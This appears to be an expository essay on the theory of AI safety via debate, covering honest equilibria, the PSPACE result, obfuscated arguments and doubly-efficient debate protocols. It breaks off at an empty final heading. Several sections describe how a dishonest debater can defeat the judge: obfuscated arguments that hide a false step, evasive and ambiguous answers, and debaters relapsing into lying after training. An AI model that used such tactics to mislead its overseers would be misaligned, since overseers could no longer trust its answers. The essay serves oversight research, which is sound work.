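# Honest equilibria and honest strategies that beat every opponent in AI debate

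## Debate as a game and as a proof

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two models answer the same question and argue before a judge, who picks a winner, and only the winner is rewarded. The judge is far weaker than either debater, and in practice would be a person with limited time. The hope is that models learn to answer truthfully, because a model that gives a false answer gives its opponent something to expose.

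Whether the hope is sound is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have since proved theorems about it. These theorems draw on game theory, the study of what players with conflicting interests will do, and on complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Complexity theorists studied debates between rival provers long before anyone applied them to AI. Drucker traces the subject to the 1970s in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*.

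### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, both agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning, which makes the game zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a statement that the judge can assess and the other agent cannot answer, rather than covering every consideration for and against the two places.

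After training, the model can state its answer without a debate, as in the second step. So a useful theorem has to cover the answers debaters choose as well as the judge's verdict on them.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

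### Human judgement as an oracle

A theorem about debate needs a mathematical model of the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) splits the judge into two parts. The verifier is a fast program that applies the rules of the debate and outputs the verdict. The human-judgement oracle is a black box that answers a single question with yes or no, as a human judge would.

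Both the verifier and the debaters may query the oracle, but only the verifier's queries take human time. A person has to answer those, whereas a debater is a model that predicts what a person would say from what it has already learned about people.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and run the statistics. The plan corresponds to a computer program, and the question "does this study contain a clear flaw?" corresponds to an oracle query. Carrying out the whole plan could take a great many queries, and the debate is meant to settle the result with only a few.

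In this set-up, the "correct" answer is defined as the one the plan would yield if the oracle answered every query in it. If people would misjudge the caffeine studies, their misjudgement counts as the truth, and the error cannot be detected with a theorem of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow an oracle whose answers vary at random, as when three raters in four see a flaw, but they leave an oracle that is wrong on some of the queries as an open problem.

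Complexity theory has powerful methods that let a single untrusted prover convince a weak verifier, but they require the full code of the computation under dispute, and nobody can write down the code of human judgement. When the computation includes human judgement as a black box, the main theorems behind those methods are false. Having two provers compete avoids this problem.

### Strategies, replies and equilibria

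A strategy is a plan that specifies what a debater will say next after every possible sequence of earlier moves. A mixed strategy chooses among such plans at random. A strategy is a best reply to an opponent's strategy if no other strategy scores higher against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. An honest equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that yields the correct answer.

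A securing strategy earns at least a stated payoff against every opponent. A dominant strategy is a best reply to every opponent strategy. Dominance is more demanding, because a strategy can guarantee the stated payoff and still earn less than another strategy would against a careless opponent.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest expected payoff to which the other can limit that player. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Karlin and Peres (2015) prove in *Game Theory, Alive*. They call the shared payoff the value of the game.

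A game with two choices on each side is enough to show how these notions differ. The prover tells the truth or lies, and the opponent challenges or accepts. The entries are the prover's payoffs, and the opponent's payoffs are their negatives.

| | Opponent challenges | Opponent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prover tells the truth | 0 | 0 |
| Prover lies | 0 (no penalty) or −1 (penalty) | 1 |

In the version without a penalty, truth paired with a challenge is an equilibrium, since the prover would still earn 0 by lying and the opponent would gain nothing by accepting. A lie paired with a challenge is also an equilibrium. The prover cannot do better than 0, and an opponent who stopped challenging would lose 1. Every mixture of the two is an equilibrium as well. Lying is the prover's dominant strategy, because it never earns less than the truth and earns more whenever the opponent accepts.

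Now suppose the prover loses 1 when a lie is challenged. If the prover ever lies, the opponent does best to challenge every time, and against constant challenges the prover does best to tell the truth, so no equilibrium includes lying. In every equilibrium, the prover tells the truth and the opponent accepts at most half the time. If the opponent accepted more often, the prover would do better by lying. With a penalty of k, the opponent may accept up to a fraction k/(1 + k) of the time, so a penalty of 9 keeps the prover honest even if the opponent accepts nine claims in ten. Whatever the penalty, truth is still not dominant, because against an opponent who always accepts, the prover gets 1 for lying and 0 for telling the truth.

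The game assumes that a challenge always exposes a lie. Suppose instead that it does so only with probability p, and that a lie that survives earns 1. If the penalty for an exposed lie is 1, lying to an opponent who always challenges earns 1 − 2p on average. When p is below one half, this is positive and no honest equilibrium remains. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly find it, so p is near zero.

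### Equilibrium strategies already hold against everyone

In a zero-sum game, a theorem about an honest equilibrium gives a proof-like guarantee, because the honest strategy earns at least its equilibrium payoff against every opponent, not only one that plays its equilibrium strategy. To see why, take any equilibrium and let v be the prover's payoff in it. The opponent is playing a best reply, so no other opponent strategy would push the prover below v. The prover's strategy therefore earns at least v against every opponent. By the same argument, the opponent's strategy holds every prover to at most v.

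The lecture chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* proves that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, which is the value of the game. It also proves that equilibria are interchangeable, so the prover's strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent's strategy from another also form an equilibrium.

Interchangeability gives a test for whether *every* equilibrium is honest. Suppose the opponent has a strategy that holds the prover to v and against which any lie earns strictly less than v. Pairing that strategy with the prover's strategy from any equilibrium gives another equilibrium, so the prover's strategy cannot assign any probability to lying. In the small game, always challenging passes this test if the prover loses 1 for a challenged lie, but fails if the prover loses nothing, because the lie then earns exactly v.

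One limit of the argument is that it needs a zero-sum payoff. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a game in which a prover always argues for "yes" while the verifier, which also learns, tries to be right. When the true answer is "yes", both players do better if the verifier says "yes", so the game is not zero-sum. It has a useless Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can set up a system of checkable proofs alone. Debate avoids this problem because its verifier follows fixed rules and only the debaters are players.

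The other limit is that "every opponent" means every opponent the game allows. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a debate protocol to include a set of permitted strategies for each side, such as all language models of a given architecture and size. An equilibrium strategy's guarantee does not cover opponents outside that set.

### Completeness and soundness

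In an interactive proof, one powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak but trusted verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two standard conditions. Completeness means that if the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept it, except with some small probability of error. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it whatever prover it faces, except with some small probability of error. The two error probabilities must add up to less than 1.

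Debate has two provers, and this changes both conditions. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) use, debater A argues for "yes" and debater B for "no":

- Completeness c: if the correct answer is "yes", the honest A wins with probability at least c against every possible B.
- Soundness s: if the correct answer is "no", the honest B keeps every possible A to a winning probability of at most s.

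Here c is above one half and s is below it, so in game terms, whichever debater defends the correct answer has a securing strategy. Where the honest side wins with certainty, that strategy is also dominant, since no reply could do better than a certain win. For an oracle that answers at random, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, which gives the honest debater a securing strategy but not obviously a dominant one. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

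Soundness is in one respect a weaker safeguard in a debate than in an interactive proof, because the verifier relies on an honest opponent, B, to refute false claims. If B is lazy or incompetent, a false claim can pass. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which one of the two players writes only random strings. That player needs no skill and has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

Formal definitions of debate often alternate many times between "for every" and "there is". *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) requires that for every opening message from the dishonest side there is an answer, such that for every next message there is a further answer, and so on to a correct verdict. The whole chain of answers is a single strategy for all opponents, which the honest debater can fix in advance. It depends only on what the opponent writes,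 so the honest debater never needs to know what program the opponent is running.

### Where the guarantees differ

If equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game already guarantee the game's value against every permitted opponent, a strong theorem about debate must differ from a weak one in some other way. There are four main differences.

| What to ask of a theorem | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
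|---|---|---|
| Does one honest strategy face all opponents? | No, each opponent gets its own reply | Yes, the same strategy serves against all |
| What may each side compute? | Honest play may need unlimited computation | A bounded honest debater beats even an unbounded opponent |
| On which questions does it hold? | On average over a distribution of questions | On every single question |
| Which equilibria are honest? | At least one | All of them |

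A betting game from Karlin and Peres shows the difference between having a good reply to each opposing strategy and having one strategy that works against all of them. A hider puts one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. A chooser who knew where the coins were could always get at least one. Without knowing, always picking the same hand guarantees nothing, because that hand may be empty. The best single strategy is to pick left with probability 2/3, which guarantees two thirds of a coin on average.

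If both players may randomise, the minimax theorem shows that having a good reply to every *mixed* strategy implies having one mixed strategy that does as well against all of them. The difference between a reply to each opponent and one strategy for all therefore matters when a theorem covers only replies to fixed opponents, or when no realistic debater could find and run the required mixture. The soundness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) concerns replies to each opponent. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover, as leader, commits to a strategy first and its opponent, as follower, replies as well as it can. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, regard this as a much weaker condition than a dominant strategy, and designed their own protocol to avoid relying on it.

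A strategy can exist in theory but require far more computation than any machine could perform. The theory in the 2018 proposal places no limit on what either debater can compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) limit the honest side to a running time polynomial in the length of the question, but place no limit on the dishonest side. The 2025 protocol allows the honest opponent somewhat more computation than the prover it faces. The two debaters in training would probably be copies of one model or closely related models, so a guarantee that requires only a modest advantage in computation is more useful than one that requires the honest side to be far stronger.

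In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) distinguish two standards. A debate on a given question is truth-promoting if equilibrium play produces a true answer in every possible state of the world. It is truth-promoting in expectation if the average error over those states is zero. Both standards have versions that tolerate a small error. Hammond and Adam-Day draw a similar distinction for a verifier that checks computer code. A verifier trained for average performance will usually be right about new programs, but a prover may still have a faulty program that fools it. One trained for the worst case should be hard to fool with any program. The difference matters because an average error of one percent can mean that debate always fails on one question in a hundred, and a dishonest model would have reason to look for that question.

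**One honest equilibrium or all.** Developers cannot choose which equilibrium a training run approaches, if it approaches one at all. Work on whether training approaches an equilibrium usually measures regret, which is how much less a learner earned than some fixed strategy would have. The small game without a penalty has an honest equilibrium even though lying is dominant, so a proof that such an equilibrium exists does not show that debaters will be honest. Kovařík and Carey therefore define truth promotion over all equilibrium strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) likewise count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to be right on almost all questions.

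When A must argue for "yes" and B for "no", completeness and soundness guarantee that the debater with the correct answer can win with probability at least c if that answer is "yes", and at least 1 − s if it is "no". Each debater's payoff is the same in all equilibria, so the verdict is correct at least that often in any equilibrium. Individual statements may still be false, because a debater with the correct answer may get the same payoff from a bad argument that its opponent cannot exploit.

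## The view that honest optimal play is enough

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues argued that a weak judge can get true answers from much stronger debaters if the debaters play the game well. If this is right, alignment is limited by how well developers can train debaters, not by how much a judge can understand. They support the claim with a theorem about idealised judges and a conjecture about lying.

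### What a weak judge can decide

The theorem replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The theorem concerns the yes-or-no questions that such a judge can settle as debates get longer.

With no debaters, H has to answer the question q itself, and the questions it can settle form the class P. If one debater, Alice, may supply a statement x, then H only has to check it. The answer is "yes" if there is some x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x), and the class is NP. A school timetable without clashes, for example, may be hard to find but is easy to check. If an opponent, Bob, may reply with y, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Longer debates continue the alternation, with a "there is" for each of Alice's statements and a "for every" for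 each of Bob's:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues conclude that optimal debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem.

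One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 7, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
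|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 only | 1 | 0 |

The judge has to check a few additions and notice that 15 is 3 times 5. If Alice had given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to pick. Each additional halving doubles the range that the debate can cover, so 200 halvings are enough for all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, about 10⁶⁰ numbers.

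The same method works for any deterministic computation that uses polynomial memory. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The method fails if the computation involves chance, because Alice could choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left that case open.

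### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

The theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem. A human judge is not chosen this way, so the view that honest optimal play is enough also rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues' main reason for this claim is that a lie has to fit with everything else the liar says.

Irving and colleagues tried debate informally with people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details until the dispute comes down to one pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and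 colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when both players knew how to play.

The rules also favour the honest side. A debater needs to expose only one flaw, even if the opponent has made several good points. Neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer. Both can also run on the same network, so a liar faces an opponent of equal strength. Self-play of this kind had already produced superhuman Go programs.

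Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. They then had an honest player and a liar each commit to a digit and take turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, but on only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit, which supports the idea that having to be consistent makes lying hard. Both players chose moves by searching thousands of continuations with full access to the judge, so their play was close to optimal. But neither player could misreport a pixel, and the game lasted six moves.

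### A worst-case theorem for unlimited debaters

The PSPACE theorem gives more than an equilibrium, because it is a worst-case result over both questions and opponents. It holds for every question in the class, and whichever debater is defending the correct answer has a strategy that wins with certainty against every possible opponent. Such a strategy is dominant, and no later protocol can offer a stronger guarantee against opponents.

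The weakness is the amount of computation the honest strategy needs. Alice has to know the count of primes in whichever range Bob disputes to defend a true count, and Bob has to know which half contains the error to refute a false one. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps (roughly 10³⁰) for numbers of up to 200 binary digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main objection in 2023 was that the honest strategy in the original framework may have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

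Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect practical learning algorithms to cover all of PSPACE. A defender of their view can add that if neither debater can count the primes, debate has not failed by leaving the count unknown, because its aim is to draw out what the models do know. The view is harder to defend if a debater knows that a claim is false and still cannot win the debate about it.

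### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020) described in *Debate update* how a dishonest debater can bring this about. In their example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, has any prime factors other than itself.

A computer can quickly show that a number is composite without finding a factor. One such test uses the fact that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The honest debater can present such a test with a proof that it never classifies a prime as composite.

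The dishonest debater answers that the number has no factors, and supports this with two claims: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above it. The claims only need to cover numbers up to the square root, because every composite number has a factor in that range. For 91, the claims might be that no factor lies from 2 to 5 and that none lies from 6 to 9, and anybody can see that the second is false because 7 divides 91. For RSA-2048, the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which. If the dishonest debater has chosen X well, the two look equally likely to be false.

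The honest debater can only guess which half to dispute. After a wrong guess, every remaining claim is true, and the dishonest debater wins. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. A debater who could always choose correctly could factor RSA-2048 with about a thousand such choices. Lying is therefore advantageous, as it is in the two-by-two game when a challenge rarely exposes a lie.

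The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint by saying that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake that is hard to find. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's argument contains a flaw but cannot point to one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

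The number this example needs gets larger as factoring methods improve. Weis reports in *RSA-896* (2026) that he factored an 896-bit challenge number with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 1,024-bit number would take about thirty times as much work as that record, and RSA-2048 about 35 billion times as much. Kovacs reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) that AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys. Rumours that RSA-2048 had been broken circulated in early December, but Stone's *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (2026) found no public evidence for them as of 5 December. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a fast method would let the honest debater find the false claim at once.

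The problem also arises without factoring. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and nobody knows which. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

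Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters would not need unlimited computation, because a trained model might represent a huge argument compactly and expand only the disputed parts. They came to regard this hope as too optimistic. By their analysis, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in the class MA, which are those for which one prover can write out a complete proof of polynomial length and a verifier that uses random choices can check it. A long debate between such debaters can therefore settle only questions that a single written proof could also settle, although it might still save the judge from reading the whole proof.

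### The experiments with human debaters

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example itself would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so a failure to find the factor proves nothing. But they were worried by their experience with people, where they saw no such way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

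In their experiments, human debaters argued about physics problems (one involved an iceberg, another a ball on a string) before judges who knew less physics. Judges recruited online were at first inattentive or bad at reasoning, so the team added a screening test. To pass, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which ensured that the debate problems were too hard for them.

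The team changed the rules as debaters found ways to cheat. When dishonest debaters evaded questions in free discussion, the team required both sides to break their answers into subquestions. Each round then moved on to one disputed subquestion, and whoever won the last round won the debate. When dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the team added cross-examination. Because a human debater cannot be copied, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered questions about its meaning in the debater's place.

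These changes did not stop obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that sounded like part of an honest argument and had about an even chance of being true if the main answer was false, then defend it with more subclaims of the same kind. After enough rounds, the debater had either reached a true claim, which was easy to defend, or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

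Honest arguments could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out two as trees, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, where the judge has to decide, the widest disagreement was between about 100% and 96% confidence in a claim. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Yet such small differences matter a great deal in a long argument. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 29%.

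*Debate update* gives worked examples but no overall win rates, so it does not show how often a dishonest debater would succeed. A reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert might well sense that it was, but only from having solved many similar problems, and that such experience is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson.

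The evidence is weak as a measurement, but it matters for any guarantee that must hold against every opponent, because one reliable way of cheating breaks such a guarantee. Irving and others had already pointed out that optimal play could be computationally intractable. The experiments showed that ordinary people could often deliberately create situations where it is. One later remedy is to have debaters attach estimated probabilities to their subclaims.

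### Whether a judge can recognise an honest equilibrium

Obfuscated arguments are a problem even for a judge who never makes mistakes. Human judges also make mistakes, and optimal play leads to whatever answer the particular judge rewards. Irving and colleagues expected that if the judge were competent enough, debate would be limited mainly by the models' capacity, but they left open whether people are that competent.

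Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, considers a judge who is easily misled but can be corrected. His central assumption is that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. In his game, a debater gains 1 point for a statement that seems to the judge to defeat the previous one, loses 2 points if the opponent's reply seems to defeat that statement, and gets nothing for conceding. If the opponent is honest and the debate is likely enough to continue, a false objection gains 1 point and then loses 2, so honesty is an equilibrium.

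The honest equilibrium may not be the only one. Good arguments might also have rebuttals that are false but convincing. A debater facing a dishonest opponent would then have no particular reason to prefer true statements, since the opponent could rebut true and false ones alike.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, considered the worst case, in which every argument, good or bad, has a convincing defeater. He argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions could then make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish true statements from false ones. Demski agreed and added a note to the post saying that a human judge could not tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

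Demski also abandoned most of the argument for the unequal scoring. Shah had pointed out that with a 2-point penalty, the first debater could lie and the second might concede, fearing that an honest objection would get a false but convincing reply.

Shah thought that ordinary zero-sum debate could work under a stronger assumption about the judge. Suppose every correct answer has a finite tree of supporting claims, the judge can check the claims at the ends of the branches, and the judge never draws a wrong conclusion from correct subanswers. Then an honest debater who speaks first always wins if the debate can go on long enough, because each challenge brings the debate one step closer to a claim the judge can check.

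Demski objected that this works only if the opponent has to challenge the honest debater's claims. Suppose Alice proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Bob could argue separately that the answer is 5, say that some step of Alice's proof must be wrong, and draw the judge into an argument that never ends. Shah answered that the rules could require the debate to explore both arguments in parallel, which would double the work. A commenter who had worked on the debate rules added that an answer with a short enough supporting argument would beat one whose argument did not finish within the debate. But the commenter thought that if the debaters had limited computation, obfuscated arguments would still restrict debate to roughly the questions in NP.

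Shah's assumption describes a judge much like H in the PSPACE theorem. Demski was not confident that people are like that, and preferred to assume only that false defeaters are harder to find than true ones. But this is an assumption about training, since at a true equilibrium the debaters would already have found every defeater. Demski's best argument for it was that debaters who have become honest might stay honest, because they would have to learn to lie well in a single training step to benefit from lying. He admitted that it would be hard to become confident in this argument's assumptions. Irving and colleagues had already described how it could fail. Once both debaters are honest, they stop practising against lies and forget how to refute them, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

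## An affordable honest strategy that beats everyone: doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 theory, an honest debater can beat every opponent, but doing so may take around 10³⁰ steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduced this number in their 2023 paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, by restricting debates to computations that people could in principle check step by step. In these debates, the honest debater does little more work than the computation itself takes.

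Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a law or a contract, where a single phrase can matter. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same work, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but drafted laws that gave him great personal power. The legislators who passed them did not realise how much. A good lawyer could find such a phrase by reading the whole draft carefully, but developers cannot pay for that on every training example. A second model, as good at law as the one that wrote the draft, could read it and show the lawyer only the suspect phrase.

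### One strategy for every question and every opponent

A debate protocol consists of three programs: two honest debaters, A and B, and a verifier, V. A and B must run within time P, and V must run within its own time limit and make at most q oracle queries. These programs must satisfy the completeness and soundness conditions, with constants c and s, for every question and every opponent (B′ against A, or A′ against B).

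The time limit P applies to A and B but not to A′ and B′. Because "there are" comes first, the same program A must work for all questions and all opponents. A protocol is doubly efficient if P is polynomial in the length of the question, the verifier's time is roughly proportional to the length of the question and of one oracle query, and the number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the question, or ideally not at all.

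An appendix restates the definition as a family of zero-sum games, one for each question. A strategy is any program that can query the oracle, and A's payoff is the probability that V outputs "yes". In these games, the honest programs are securing strategies that run within time P.

The restatement is useful because real debaters are models of limited size. Suppose the game allows only programs that such models can run. If the honest program is one of them, the side with the correct answer still earns at least c (or 1 − s) in every equilibrium of this restricted game, because otherwise it would gain by switching to the honest program. The 2018 theorem does not carry over in this way, because the restricted game may exclude the honest strategy.

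### Halving an eight-step computation

The simplest protocol in the paper uses the halving method from 2018 and adds a count of the work it requires. In a small version of the caffeine review, a search has found eight studies, and the question is whether at least six are free of clear flaws. The program goes through the studies in order, queries the oracle about each, and keeps a running count of the sound ones. Only five are sound, but debater A argues for "yes" and reaches six by wrongly counting study 6 as sound.

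| Study | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| True count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A's count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A's counts after studies 7 and 8 are also wrong, but each follows correctly from the count before it, so the computation has only one false step. In each round, A states the count at the middle of the disputed stretch, and B picks which half to dispute next.

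| Studies in dispute | A's claim about the count | A's count in the middle | Half that B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | goes from 0 to 6 | 3 after study 4 | second |
| 5 to 8 | goes from 3 to 6 | 5 after study 6 | first |
| 5 to 6 | goes from 3 to 5 | 4 after study 5 | second |
| 6 only | goes from 4 to 5 | | |

The verifier now asks a person whether study 6 contains a clear flaw. It does, so the count should have stayed at 4, and A loses.

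A could not have escaped by stating a different count in the middle, because if a claim about a whole stretch is false, the claim about at least one of its halves is false too. If A had said that the count after study 4 was 4, for example, B would have disputed the first half. B finds the false half by running the program from the counts that A has stated, which takes eight steps in the first round, four in the second and two in the third. For a computation of T steps, the total stays below 2T.

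An honest A runs the program once, records every count and reports whichever one the protocol requires. All of its claims are true, so a dishonest critic B′ can't reach a false step whichever halves it picks, even with unlimited computation.

The verifier's work depends on how much memory the program uses, because A has to state the full contents of the memory at each halfway point. In the example, this is one small number. In a real review, it might include notes on every study so far. For a program of a million steps, the verifier would check about 20 of these snapshots. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best known method for a single untrusted prover, in which the verifier's time grows with the square of the memory.

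### Writing out the whole transcript

In a second protocol, the verifier doesn't need the snapshots. A writes out the whole transcript, and B says which entry is wrong and lists the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only the disputed entry and those earlier ones, and checks that one step. In the example, A writes 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, and B says the sixth entry is wrong. The verifier reads the fifth and sixth entries, asks a person about study 6, and rejects A's claim.

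An honest B can always find a false step in a transcript that ends in the wrong answer. B runs the program and compares the results with A's entries in order. They must differ somewhere, because the true run ends in the right answer. At the first difference, all earlier entries match the true run, so A had the right inputs for that step and still wrote the wrong result.

B has to name this first difference. The eighth entry is also a wrong count, but if B named it, the verifier would find that the count correctly stays at 6 when study 8 is flawed, and A would win. B has enough compute to rerun the whole computation, so it never has to guess where the error is, as the honest side must with an obfuscated argument.

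The transcript protocol relies on cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this term both for letting the verifier read selected parts of a debate and for questioning separate copies of the debaters. Developers can get separate copies by running the same language model several times or by deleting earlier messages from its context. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) instead restore a model to a saved earlier state, which works only if the model cannot keep notes elsewhere.

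The same protocol can handle questions for which nobody has written a plan. Suppose the researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. A proposes a plan and justifies each part of it, and the debate is then about a program that checks the justification and carries out the plan. The theorem's time limit doesn't include the work of finding a good plan, which may be much harder than defending one. If A doesn't find one, it can't defend a correct "yes". Correct "no" answers are safer, because the theorem defines "no" to mean that no plan would pass the check.

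### When people disagree

Both protocols assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. If only three in four raters see a flaw in a study, two honest runs of the program can differ, so a difference from B's own run no longer proves that A lied. The 2018 proposal had left open how to handle such random computations, since A could choose the random outcomes in its own favor.

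Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having A state probabilities while both debaters together produce the random outcomes. For each entry of the transcript:

1. A states the probability that the entry is "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole part.
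3. The entry is "yes" if the result is no greater than A's probability, and "no" otherwise.
4. B either lets the debate go on or stops it. If B stops it, the verifier puts the question to people many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with A's probability. A wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise B wins.

If B never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

Suppose A says that a rater would see a flaw in a study with probability 0.75, and the two random numbers are 0.70 and 0.60. They add up to 1.30, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.30. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other debater does. But a debater who saw the other's number first could choose its own to get any result it wanted, so the copies must not see each other's answers.

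### Small lies that add up

A can now cheat only by stating false probabilities. Nobody will notice if each one is slightly off, but over a million steps, errors of one in a million could add up to a large change in the result. The theorem therefore covers only programs that do not magnify small errors too much.

A program M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every question,

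|P(M says "yes" using O) − P(M says "yes" using O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities of "yes" that O and O′ give to any single query. This is a form of stability, and a smaller K means a more stable program. Every program of T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, so what matters is whether K is much smaller than that.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a yes-or-no survey. In the first example, a program reports the answer of one person chosen at random, so its probability of outputting "yes" is the average of everyone's probability of saying "yes". If everyone's probability shifts by 0.1 percentage points, the program's shifts by the same amount, so K is about 1.

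Another program asks 1,000 people and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If each person's answer was fixed but now has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the result is wrong about 43% of the time, so K must be more than 400.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that it is almost meaningless to ask for a statistic that one mistaken answer can flip. This is convincing for surveys but less so for long proofs, whose conclusions are well worth knowing even though one false step can invalidate them.

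### Where three fifths comes from

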